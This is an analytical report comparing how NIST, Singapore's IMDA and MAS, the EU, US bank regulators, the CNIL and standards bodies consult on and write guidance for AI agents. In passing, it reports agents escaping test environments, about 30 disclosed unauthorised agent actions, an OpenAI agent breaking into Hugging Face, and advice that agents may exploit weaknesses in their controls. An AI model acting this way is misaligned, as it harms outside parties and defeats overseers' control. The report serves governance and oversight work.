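|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agents inside enterprises | Enterprise and consumer use |
| Identity | Asks whether it should be permanent or last only for a task | Every agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is temporary |
| Human approval | Asks how to link an agent's identity to a person's, so that people can approve its actions | Warns against too many requests for approval and brings people in when the stakes rise |
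| Hostile instructions | Asks which controls prevent them or limit the damage | Treats safeguards in the model as insufficient and keeps permissions separate from the agent's own decisions |
| Records | Asks how to make an agent's logs tamper-proof | Requires a record that the agent cannot alter and that reveals tampering |

The clearest change is in the scope. Consumer agents were put off in February, but the tenets covered them by October. The August post suggests why. A company has little control over a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if the customer has given it their password. NIST acknowledged that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

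Booth and colleagues had asked how to support human approval. Six months later, NIST listed overreliance on it among the bad habits and compared it to a known attack in which criminals send a user so many login requests that the user eventually approves one. The August post also discusses several technical specifications that the concept paper hadn't named, including one for requesting narrower permissions and another for passing them along a chain of agents.

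The other rows are weaker evidence that the comments influenced the tenets. The February questions already asked how to make logs tamper-proof, which suggests the authors had decided that they should be. Those questions also included the principle of least access and the idea of tracing an agent's actions to a person. According to Biometric Update, the comments and NIST's other contacts with stakeholders directly shaped the tenets. That is believable for the scope and for human approval, but elsewhere the comments may mainly have confirmed what the authors already thought.

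Influence is also harder to trace here than with the RFI. People emailed their comments on the concept paper, and NIST warned them that it might have to release those comments under freedom of information law. The centre has since published a summary, according to NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The summary is quicker to read than 600 responses, but it includes only what its writers thought worth keeping.

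The tenets are interim. NIST accepts that current technology can't fully satisfy all of them, and the centre plans to test them in demonstrations before it publishes a full practice guide with working examples. Wallsten and Oh Lam's concern about competition applies more to that guide than to the tenets, because an example system has to use particular vendors' products, whereas a principle such as temporary access favours no vendor. However, the concept paper carries NIST's usual disclaimer that naming a product doesn't mean endorsing it.

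Comments now have no fixed deadline. The NCCoE releases material as it is ready, reviews responses on a rolling basis and invites people to join a "community of interest". This suits a fast-moving subject, and a reader who spots an error can report it without waiting for the next official draft. It probably also favours organisations that can pay someone to follow the project, since nobody announces when a decision is about to be settled.

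The comments under the August post are a small sample of public feedback. One commenter pointed out that an agent may have valid permission at the start of a task, then change tools, hand work to another agent and end up doing something nobody had approved. Another argued that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does there. These are serious objections to a project built on identity and permissions. Several other commenters described their own products, although NIST's rules for the page don't allow commenters to promote commercial products.

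### Listening sessions and the incident workshop

Written consultations favour organisations with staff who can write submissions, and meetings are one way to reach others. When NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, it promised listening sessions, starting in April, on what keeps particular sectors from adopting AI, especially agents. The initiative's aims include industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. NIST also presented it as a way to secure American dominance in the technology.

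The subject of a meeting affects what people say there. In a session about barriers to adoption, a bank would more naturally complain about unclear rules or incompatible software than argue that it shouldn't use agents for some tasks at all. An agency that draws on such sessions for risk guidance should ask separately whether some tasks shouldn't be given to agents.

The workshop on 14 May was about failures. NIST invited AI developers, incident responders, operators of critical infrastructure, academics and officials, among others, and more than 400 people took part. The programme lists 18 speakers and panellists, not counting the officials who opened the workshop. Five worked for companies (Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google, Hugging Face and Zenity), three for NIST, one for Japan's AI Safety Institute and two for universities. The other seven came from nonprofits with quite different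 interests. MITRE and IQT work closely with the US government, the Frontier Model Forum represents large AI developers, and the AI Incident Database collects reports of harm.

In the opening slides of NIST's *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) divided incidents into two categories. In the first, someone attacks an AI system, for example by stealing the model or corrupting its training data. In the second, an AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction. They proposed a separate stream of work for each and asked whether the field needed any other guidance.

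NIST published its report on the workshop on 2 November, as announced in its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The road map MeriTalk describes has the same two streams as the slides, with a Part A on cyberattacks against AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse and malfunction.

Participants seem to have had more influence on what NIST added. They asked for monitoring that captures an agent's reasoning as well as its network traffic, common formats for incident reports, and exercises in which staff practise responding to an agent failure. ExecutiveGov reports that they also wanted contracts to specify when a vendor must notify its customers of an incident. The road map includes work on monitoring, evidence and information-sharing, along with guidance specific to agents. It has no deadlines, so an organisation that needs a procedure for agent incidents this year can't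 count on having that guidance in time.

### Task Group 8 and the October practices

NIST, NSA and CISA had published one document on the road map, their ten practices, on 16 October, before the report came out. CAISSI developed the practices with NSA's AI security centre and CISA. The three groups used established procedures for cyber incidents and CAISSI's experience of testing advanced models securely, according to ExecutiveGov. Members of Task Group 8 of the NIST SI Consortium gave feedback.

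The consortium began in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. Organisations that wanted to join sent NIST a letter describing the expertise, data or models they could contribute, and NIST signed a cooperative research agreement with those it selected. Anyone with an email address could comment on the concept paper, whether or not they belonged to the consortium.

Task Group 8 deals with the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. MeriTalk describes it as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. Few organisations do that, so the group probably consists largely of AI developers and specialised evaluators. A list of members would confirm or refute this, but neither ExecutiveGov nor The Vanguard USA names any members or mentions a public draft in its account of the release. If NIST had set up a formal advisory committee instead,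 US law would generally have required open meetings.

The group can't have had long to work on the text. NIST's opening slides in May don't mention it, and the November report still says NIST plans to convene it, although its members had already commented on a finished document by then. That passage was presumably out of date by publication, but it suggests the group was new.

There are reasons to consult a small group rather than the public. Only a few organisations had experienced the events the agencies were writing about, so a general call for comments would mostly have brought in opinions from people who had never run such a test. A company may also be more candid in a small group, since it is unlikely to describe how an agent escaped from its test environment in a letter that NIST may have to release. The agencies were also short of time. Several leading developers reported over the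 summer that their models had escaped from test environments, and the practices came out while the companies were still changing their procedures.

An agency can draw on a consortium and still invite public comment. In earlier work on agents, NIST used its consortium's expertise to classify the tools that agents use. One grid sorted tools by whether they could only read, make limited changes or change anything, and by whether the environment was trusted or untrusted. NIST published the result and invited readers to comment on it and adapt it.

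Outsiders can trace the history of at least one idea in the October practices, but only because the early steps were public. In their answers to the RFI in March, Anthropic and Microsoft both said that existing definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that has permission to act and causes harm. In May, Raunak and Cihon proposed a category for harm that an AI system causes without anyone attacking it. In October the agencies defined the "SI control incident", in which the agent itself departs from its instructions. The companies' comments may not have caused the change, since the escapes over the summer would have made the gap obvious anyway.

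IMDA's framework was almost nine months older than the practices, and six cyber security agencies had published their advice in May, so National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* is too generous in calling the practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents. CyberScoop, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, describes them more narrowly and accurately as the most detailed federal guidance on securing the environments in which developers test models.

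### Singapore published first

IMDA reversed the usual order by publishing its framework for agents before collecting feedback on it. Version 1.0 came out in January 2026, when NIST was still asking its first questions, and companies could start using it at once. More than 60 companies sent feedback, and IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May.

People can give more specific comments on a framework they have tried to use than in response to an RFI, where they have to guess what guidance would help. A company that has tried to apply IMDA's framework can report that a definition doesn't fit its system or that a recommended check is impractical. These comments are also easier to act on because they refer to a particular passage. Outsiders can compare the two versions to see how IMDA responded, for example by lengthening the list of an agent's parts.

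Some companies contributed case studies to the framework as well as comments. Dayos, for example, described its IT support agent. Such examples help readers who have never assessed an agent by showing how a general principle applies to decisions about particular tasks.

The drawback is that the first version is published without public comment. For four months, organisations that followed version 1.0 relied on IMDA's own judgement and whatever advice it had taken privately. Mistakes are also harder to correct in a published text than in a draft, since companies may already have built procedures around them. These drawbacks are usually acceptable for voluntary guidance, though they would make this a poor way to write rules with penalties. Nobody has to follow version 1.0, and a company that needs advice now may prefer an imperfect text to a list of questions.

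IMDA's acknowledgements list about 62 names under "Industry" and eight government agencies. They have no heading for academia or civil society, where a university laboratory, trade union or consumer group would normally appear. The "Industry" heading can cover firms that sell agents, firms that use them, consultancies, auditors and law firms, whose interests differ. For example, a vendor benefits from guidance that makes agents easier to sell, while a bank that buys one wants the vendor to carry more of the responsibility. Someone assessing the framework would therefore learn more about the range of interests consulted by sorting the names by what each organisation does with agents.

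### Six cyber agencies, one text

The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) share intelligence and often publish cyber security advice together. In May 2026 six of their agencies put their names to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It is unclear whether anyone outside the agencies commented before publication, so readers can't assume it went through a consultation like NIST's and have to rely on the agencies' own expertise.

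These agencies have considerable expertise because they investigate real attacks and know things about attackers that they can't publish. Six of them have to agree on the wording, so each can catch another's mistakes. For a company that works in several of the countries, one shared text is more convenient than five slightly different ones.

However, agreement among the six agencies is weaker evidence than it may appear. They do similar work, exchange information and see the same kinds of attack, so they are likely to overlook the same things. A hospital manager or a workplace safety specialist would ask different questions about an agent. The agencies could have learned of those questions by releasing a public draft, which would have revealed little about their sources. They may have had good reasons not to release one, such as speed, but readers don't know those reasons and so can't judge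 them.

### How each way of working fails

An open consultation fails if comments make no difference. An agency can't follow every comment, because respondents contradict one another, but rejecting a comment becomes a problem when nobody can find out the reason. A US regulator making a binding rule generally has to answer the significant comments it receives, while an agency writing voluntary guidance has no such general duty and can choose whether to explain its decisions.

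The App Association warned about small developers, but the tenets don't make an organisation's size a factor in how strictly it applies each one. Organisations decide that according to the risk of what the agent does, its environment, and the data and tools it can use. NIST may have rejected the association's point, put it off until the practice guide or considered it covered. A short table listing each main request, what NIST did with it and why would make this clear. It would take the staff a few days and help them notice requests they had overlooked.

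Someone checking what became of a comment has to look at everything the agency has published on the subject, because a point missing from one document may be addressed in another. For example, the identity tenets contain no clear answer to the Future of Life Institute's argument about agents that avoid detection. But the institute had responded to CAISI's RFI, a different project, and the October practices include advice that operators should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their controls.

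In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, argues that the small group of experts behind the October practices left out people whose problems its members don't share. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half of these cases affected an outside party. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and none of the affected outsiders was doing either at the time.

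A Hugging Face employee sat on the May panel about who is responsible for what when agents cause incidents. After an OpenAI agent broke into the company in July, Hugging Face needed to know how to detect an intruding agent, which records to keep and whom to call. Advice on running a safer test wouldn't have helped with any of that, which makes the company an awkward example for the agencies.

Mitiga sells help with security incidents, so it has a commercial interest in more guidance for victims. In the TechRadar article, its executive also overstates one gap, complaining that the practices neglect the credentials through which agents act. The practices refer to a separate NIST text on protecting such credentials, and the tenets on agent identity came out 11 days later. The executive's main point still holds. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, according to the article. Developers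 and victims have different views on how long is acceptable, and a group of developers and evaluators hears only the developers' view. The agencies could have kept the same experts and also shown a draft to a few organisations that agents had already harmed.

A different weakness of IMDA's approach is that most of the people who comment have adopted agents. Companies that tried an agent, lost money and went back to their old software have little reason to help improve the framework, as do companies that read version 1.0 and decided against agents. Employees and customers who deal with an agent every day may not know that the framework exists. IMDA is therefore more likely to hear that a safeguard is too expensive than that one was missing.

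The case studies have the same bias, because companies volunteer their successes and choose which figures to include. IMDA could require an error rate, which Dayos left out, before publishing a case. It could also offer to publish anonymous accounts from organisations that have withdrawn an agent.

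## How regulators turn guidance into something they can enforce

A bank can ignore NIST's advice on agents without any response from NIST, but it has to take its supervisor's advice more seriously because the supervisor inspects the bank and can order it to change its practices.

The power to enforce guidance affects how regulators produce it. A regulator needs a legal mandate, usually from a statute that sets out what it may write about. Before making a binding rule, it generally has to consult the people the rule will affect. The text should also have a defined effect, so that a company knows what it gains by following the text and what it risks by departing from it.

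Regulators often do not have to consult before issuing guidance, because it is not formally binding. Companies may still follow it exactly, because the regulator that wrote it will later judge their conduct. The guidance then works much like a rule, even though the regulator did not go through the procedure for making one.

Faced with agents, a regulator can write a new text, interpret an old one or wait. Most of the regulators in this table have combined these options:

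| Regulator | Text | Choice on agents | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Code of practice for general-purpose AI, 10 July 2025 | New text for models, old law interpreted for agents | Signatories can use the code to show compliance |
| Three US bank regulators | Revised model-risk guidance, 17 April 2026 | Wait | None for agents, which are out of scope |
| One of the three, the OCC | Framework for examiners, 4 November 2026 | Interpret existing duties | No new duties, but examiners may refer to it |
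| Monetary Authority of Singapore | AI risk guidelines, 7 October 2026 | New text for all AI, with more on agents possibly to follow | Supervisory expectations, in phases from October 2027 |
| France's CNIL | Exploratory note, 20 July 2026 | Interpret, tentatively | None of its own, though data-protection law applies |

### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots and most agents. It states some duties very broadly. For example, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. Article 56 therefore tells the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code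 of Practice*.

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act came into force. Nearly 1,000 took part in the opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page from March 2025. They included model providers, companies that build on those models, industry associations, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. A separate public consultation on general-purpose AI drew more than 430 responses. Member states followed the work through their representatives on the AI Board, and public bodies from other parts of the world observed.

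Because a thousand participants were too many to write a document together, the AI Office divided the work among four groups and appointed chairs and vice-chairs to lead the discussions and write the drafts. It chose them from independent experts who had expressed interest, based on their expertise, experience and independence, and on a balance of countries and genders. The chairs and vice-chairs numbered 13, according to *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

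The chairs published their first draft on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. After each draft, participants could comment at online meetings or in writing. They had less than four weeks, over Christmas, to send written comments on the second draft, and only 19 days for the third. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the chairs concentrated in the second draft on clarifying the text, adding detail and taking account of a provider's size.

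The chairs were supposed to finish the code by May 2025, but the final version appeared on 10 July. The duties it explains took effect in August, so providers had only a few weeks to study it first.

The Commission and the AI Board then assessed the code and confirmed that it was an adequate way for providers to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Finally, each provider decides whether to sign the code.

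### What a signature is worth

Signing the code of practice changes how a provider proves that it complies with the AI Act, but the provider's duties stay the same. The European Commission promises in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* that signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways. A provider that refuses to sign has to find its own way to persuade the AI Office that it complies.

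For the first year, the AI Office had no power to enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a provider to correct a problem. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Fines of that size make a voluntary code hard to ignore. A provider can depart from the code without breaking the law, and its own method may even be better, but it has to defend that method to the same office that organised the drafting, which takes lawyers and evidence. Many companies will find it cheaper to sign, so the drafting matters more than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Commission probably wants them to sign, at least until harmonised standards for these models exist.

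### Complaints about access to the drafters

Model providers had better access to the chairs than other participants. They took part in the plenary like everyone else, but the AI Office also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs in each round of drafting. The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first public draft, and the AI Office scheduled the fourth for late March 2025.

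IAPP reports that civil society groups and safety advocates argued that the drafters gave in too readily to technology companies' demands. Industry groups mostly complained that the code was too restrictive. Some politicians who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, pressed the Commission not to let the code weaken the Act.

The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the code is addressed mainly to providers. It added that the AI Office was making the discussions transparent and giving all participants access to the information.

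Both sides would have complained about almost any text, so their complaints don't show that the chairs found a fair middle. The workshops made sense for questions that only providers could answer, such as whether a proposed test was feasible. But a company that meets the chairs in a small group can explain an objection, hear the response and try again, while a small charity that sends written comments competes with hundreds of other participants for the chairs' attention. As with NIST's consultations, a published list of requests and decisions would let outsiders judge whether the companies had supplied facts or won concessions.

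### How far the code reaches agents

The code applies to models, so for the assistant that arranges meetings, it covers the company that provides the language model but not the company that connects it to a calendar and an email account and decides what the model may do with them.

The code addresses agents mainly in its safety and security chapter, which applies to providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that these providers must consider what a model can do autonomously and how people might use it in agents. A model's autonomy and tool use can also help determine whether it is classified as having systemic risk.

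The chapter doesn't apply when a small firm builds an agent on a less capable model, even if the agent can make payments from all the firm's accounts.

The European Commission has updated its answers to common questions to confirm that the AI Act covers agents, the law firm ECIJA reported in May in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) ("brokers" are agents, and "RIA" is the AI Act). The Act doesn't define an agent. The Commission reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some kind of interface, which makes it an AI system. The rules for models and the rules for systems therefore both apply.

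For the agent itself, the main rules are these:

- The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities may require developers to build in safeguards.
- Since 2 August 2026, agents that interact with people or generate content have had to meet transparency rules. For example, people must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI.
- From 2 December 2027, agents that count as high-risk systems must meet further requirements. For those built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

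The AI Office enforces the bans and the transparency rules when the same company provides the agent and its model, and national authorities handle most other cases, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Code would come under the AI Office, while a small firm's meeting assistant built on another company's model would normally come under a national authority. The AI Office has also opened a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its provider. Firms that build agents are well placed to notice when a model doesn't behave as its provider promised.

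The Commission's guidelines on the transparency rules, from 20 July 2026, also deal with agents, using them and chatbots as examples, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from an industry foundation. The Act requires the Commission to issue these guidelines, and the European Commission (2026) describes them as practical help for both authorities and companies. They aren't binding, but the Commission wants them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so a company that ignores them runs the risk that its national authority will follow them. The guidelines came out less than two weeks before the rules took effect, which left little time for anyone who had to redesign a product.

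### Whether the AI Act is ready for agents

Critics argue that a law written before companies widely deployed agents can't deal with them properly. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for the audit firm Eticas, call this a "structural governance gap" in the major AI regulations. They also complain more broadly that laws require qualities such as accuracy and fairness without explaining how to measure them.

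A rule that a system must protect confidential data doesn't specify which tests the system has to pass, and the result can depend on the test. Published tests of an early version of GPT-4 placed a person's email address in the model's context and checked whether the model would reveal it. The model never did when the prompt contained no example of such a leak, but it revealed the address 51% of the time with one example and 84% of the time with three.

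The Commission replies that agents don't need their own category because the existing definitions cover them. It also calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary". The AI Office is monitoring developments and has invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents.

The Commission is right that a company can't escape the Act by calling its product an agent. But this doesn't resolve the auditors' complaint about measurement, and the call for bids suggests that the Commission knows it needs better tests. Eticas has a commercial interest because it sells audits, and it keeps most of its scoring thresholds private. Those are reasons to be careful about its method, but the difficulty it describes is real.

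Because of delays, an agent that screens job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act, won't have to meet the Act's additional requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027. The European Commission could use the time to explain who is responsible when one company provides the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on responsibilities along this chain among its planned texts.

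### US bank regulators leave agents out

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan or to estimate losses, and since 2011 US regulators have published guidance on the risk that these models are wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance. They say they based the new text on supervisory experience and industry feedback, and they mention no public draft.

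A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". This reason isn't very convincing, since banks need advice most when a technology is new. A better reason would have been that the guidance's methods are hard to apply to agents. It defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, and it recommends comparing those estimates with actual outcomes. A bank can do this with a model that predicts how many borrowers will default, but it is much harder with an agent that takes a different series of actions for each customer and runs on a language model that its supplier may change at any time.

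For agents, the same footnote refers banks to their own risk-management and governance practices, which should guide the choice of controls. The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank can therefore still face action over a badly controlled agent, but the guidance doesn't describe good control. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) makes the same criticism. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future".

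Meanwhile, by June, examiners were already asking about AI in every bank examination, according to one of the unnamed sources in *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report published by CNA. By October, all three regulators wanted to know how banks limit their agents, trace their decisions and shut them down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report, published by Khaleej Times. Banks had to answer without a published text showing what the examiners were looking for.

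The OCC published an AI framework for examiners on 4 November. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes its 16 components, which fall under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The framework ranks uses of AI by their possible consequences instead of their technical sophistication, so an agent that can start customer transactions may present more risk than a more advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

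The OCC says that the framework creates no new requirements or expectations and that banks needn't assess themselves against it, according to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). But Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that examiners may refer to it during examinations, so a sensible bank will read it as a guide to what they may look for. In less than seven months the OCC had gone from waiting to interpreting banks' existing duties, though only for the banks it supervises.

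American regulators have seen banks treat guidance as law before. In 2023 the same three agencies published guidance on the risks of relying on outside suppliers. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026), they have since concluded that institutions often read it as a set of requirements, and that some applied heightened oversight to every supplier regardless of risk. The guidance also discouraged banks from working with newer suppliers. The agencies have proposed a replacement and took public comments on it until 16 November.

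This experience probably explains why the 2026 texts contain so many assurances that they are voluntary. These assurances help only if examiners also treat the texts as voluntary, because few banks will defend having no way to suspend an agent by telling an examiner that the framework is optional.

Some politicians think the regulators are already too lenient. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite of the April exclusion. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked the three agencies to rescind policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers. If examiners lose those powers, their questions about agents will matter less, whatever the framework contains.

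### Singapore covers agents in a general text

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions and named agents among the technologies the guidelines would cover (MAS, 2025). It had already reviewed how major banks used AI. The public had until 31 January 2026 to comment.

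Some respondents' questions led to clearer wording in the final guidelines of 7 October. Institutions had asked whether basic policies would be enough for minor uses of AI. MAS confirmed that they would be if poor performance was unlikely to do material harm, for example when staff use AI to proofread emails, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). It also confirmed that an institution doesn't need a special AI committee if its existing structures work.

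The guidelines require institutions to consider how much autonomy they have given an AI system when they assess its risk, but have no detailed rules for agents. Institutions also remain accountable for AI they buy from others. They have until October 2027 to set up oversight, risk assessments and an inventory of their AI uses, and until October 2028 to set up controls such as testing and monitoring. MAS plans to ask the sector in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

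By October 2027, a bank in Singapore with a customer service agent that can refund card charges should have listed the agent, assessed its risk and recorded who is accountable for it. The April guidance sets no expectations for an American bank with the same agent, although the bank's examiner may ask about it at the next visit.

MAS covered agents even though it faced the same fast-moving technology as the American regulators, so novelty alone didn't force the Americans to leave agents out. A general text can set basic duties that will probably outlast the current generation of agents, and regulators can add the details later. But these duties don't specify how a bank should test whether its agent will stay within its limits.

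Singapore's banks can find practical detail in a toolkit that MAS released in March 2026. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other companies developed it in a project led by MAS, and it includes a 173-page operational handbook that covers agents, according to The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (2026). These companies know which controls are workable, but like the companies that commented on IMDA's framework, they have a reason to avoid expensive ones, so MAS shouldn't rely on the handbook alone.

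### Data-protection authorities interpret the law they have

Data-protection authorities have less freedom to wait, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to agents that process personal data. Anyone can complain about such an agent now, even if the authority hasn't published its views.

On 20 July 2026, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, and the country's AI and digital council, CIANum, published a note on AI agents. They identify situations in which the GDPR might come under strain and suggest legal and technical measures that could help, according to *Agentic AI* on Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog. The note is exploratory and doesn't set out definitive expectations, and the CNIL hasn't promised that guidance will follow.

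Under the GDPR, a company has to specify what it will use personal data for, which may be hard to do in advance when an AI agent plans its own steps. Suppose an agent that schedules meetings searches a client's old emails to work out when the client is free, and comes across details of a medical treatment. The law is fairly clear that the company must account for this use of the emails, even though nobody there chose it.

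The British and Spanish authorities have also published on agents, and the CNIL links its work to discussions among the G7 data-protection authorities. Without coordination, a company that sells one agent across Europe could face different readings of the same regulation. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, plan joint guidelines on how the AI Act and data-protection law fit together.

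An exploratory note suits questions this unsettled because the CNIL can hear objections before committing to an interpretation. The note is useful to companies mainly as a list of weak points to look for in their own agents. They can't rely on it as a defence, because a company could adopt every measure it suggests and still lose a case.

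## How standards bodies and industry groups agree on a text

EU lawmakers left most of the technical detail of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to standards bodies, which take years to agree on a text. Less formal groups of companies and volunteers publish lists and frameworks for agents within months.

Three formal committees matter most here. ISO and IEC run the international committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 ("SC 42"). In 2021, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, which is writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act. ETSI, a third European body that began in telecoms, has a committee on securing AI.

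### From proposal to publication

A company can't propose an ISO/IEC standard on its own. It has to persuade an organisation that can, usually a national standards body such as BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany. Only national bodies vote. Those that commit themselves to a committee's work are its P-members (for "participating"), and they have to vote on its drafts, while other full members may, as ISO explains. The stages and time limits come from the two organisations' common rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026):

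| Stage | What happens | Time | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, and experts from at least four or five of them |
| Working draft | Appointed experts write the text | No fixed length | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Consensus among P-members |
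| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same as for the enquiry |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks | None |

A draft can win two-thirds of the P-members' votes and still fail, because no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Suppose 30 P-members vote and nobody else does. Twenty votes in favour would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the ten against would be a third of all votes, so the draft would fail. It would need 23 in favour to pass. If ten other countries added their votes to the original 20 in favour, the ten against would be exactly a quarter of the 40 votes, and the draft would pass.

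Abstentions don't count, and a vote against a draft counts only if it comes with technical comments, which give the drafters something to act on. The committee must respond to every comment, which NIST doesn't have to do for its voluntary guidance. The responses go to the committee's members and the national bodies, so the public doesn't normally see them.

The chair can skip the committee draft if the experts already agree, and a text that needs no technical changes after the enquiry can go straight to publication. A project that hasn't reached the approval stage 36 months after the committee accepted it is cancelled automatically, unless the committee obtains an extension of up to a year. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) backed a nine-month extension for a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities, over a recorded objection from the United Kingdom. That moved the planned publication to April 2027.

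ISO normally reviews a standard within five years of publication, and its members decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. Comments that arrive with the final vote wait for this review, because by then the committee can no longer make technical changes. Five years is a long time for a text about agents, and although a committee can start a revision earlier, the revised text has to go through most of the same stages.

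### What consensus means

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, reached through a process meant to take all views into account. It doesn't have to be unanimous.

The committee's leaders judge whether the committee has reached consensus. They decide which interests count as important, and they can record an objection and proceed. Objectors have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto. If the leaders doubt that there is consensus on a committee draft, they can accept a two-thirds vote of the participating members (P-members) as sufficient. Votes alone decide the later national ballots.

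The chair of a committee and the convenor of a working group have considerable influence, especially early on, when no one is counting votes. The rules require both to act internationally rather than for their own country. Experts appointed by a national body act in a personal capacity and, in theory, don't represent the country that sent them. Their employers still pay most of them, and the rules can do little about that.

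### Agents in the formal committees

SC 42's main standards on managing AI and its risks, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, both date from 2023, before companies widely used agents. They apply to agents only because agents are AI systems. Some newer projects address practical problems more directly. For example, ISO/IEC 24970 covers event logging in AI systems, which investigators need to reconstruct what an agent did.

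In April 2026 more than 250 experts from over 35 countries met in Singapore for the committee's plenary. Singapore had proposed a standard on testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarks and red teaming, according to Indiplomacy (2026). IMDA, which wrote Singapore's framework for agents, helped to organise the meeting. A country that publishes early can bring a tested text to the international committee, which is probably one reason to do so. But if the committee accepted the proposal in 2026, the project might not reach its final vote until 2029.

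ETSI has moved faster, partly because it was building on its own earlier technical specification. On 14 January 2026 it announced EN 304 223, a European standard with baseline security requirements for AI models and systems (ETSI, 2026). The 16-page draft dates from September 2025, and a national enquiry on it closed on 30 November, according to the catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). The standard wasn't written only for agents, but a talk at ETSI's security conference in October presented it as a baseline for them, according to the programme (ETSI, 2026).

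Meeting EN 304 223 may make a company's agent more secure, but it doesn't give the company a presumption that it complies with the AI Act, because the Commission didn't ask ETSI to write standards for the Act.

Standards for agents that work with one another are further behind. ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, is setting up a group on AI security and merging two others that work on digital identity for agents. One of its experts, Taddei, said in 2026 that there was "absolutely no model" for securing agents across different suppliers' products.

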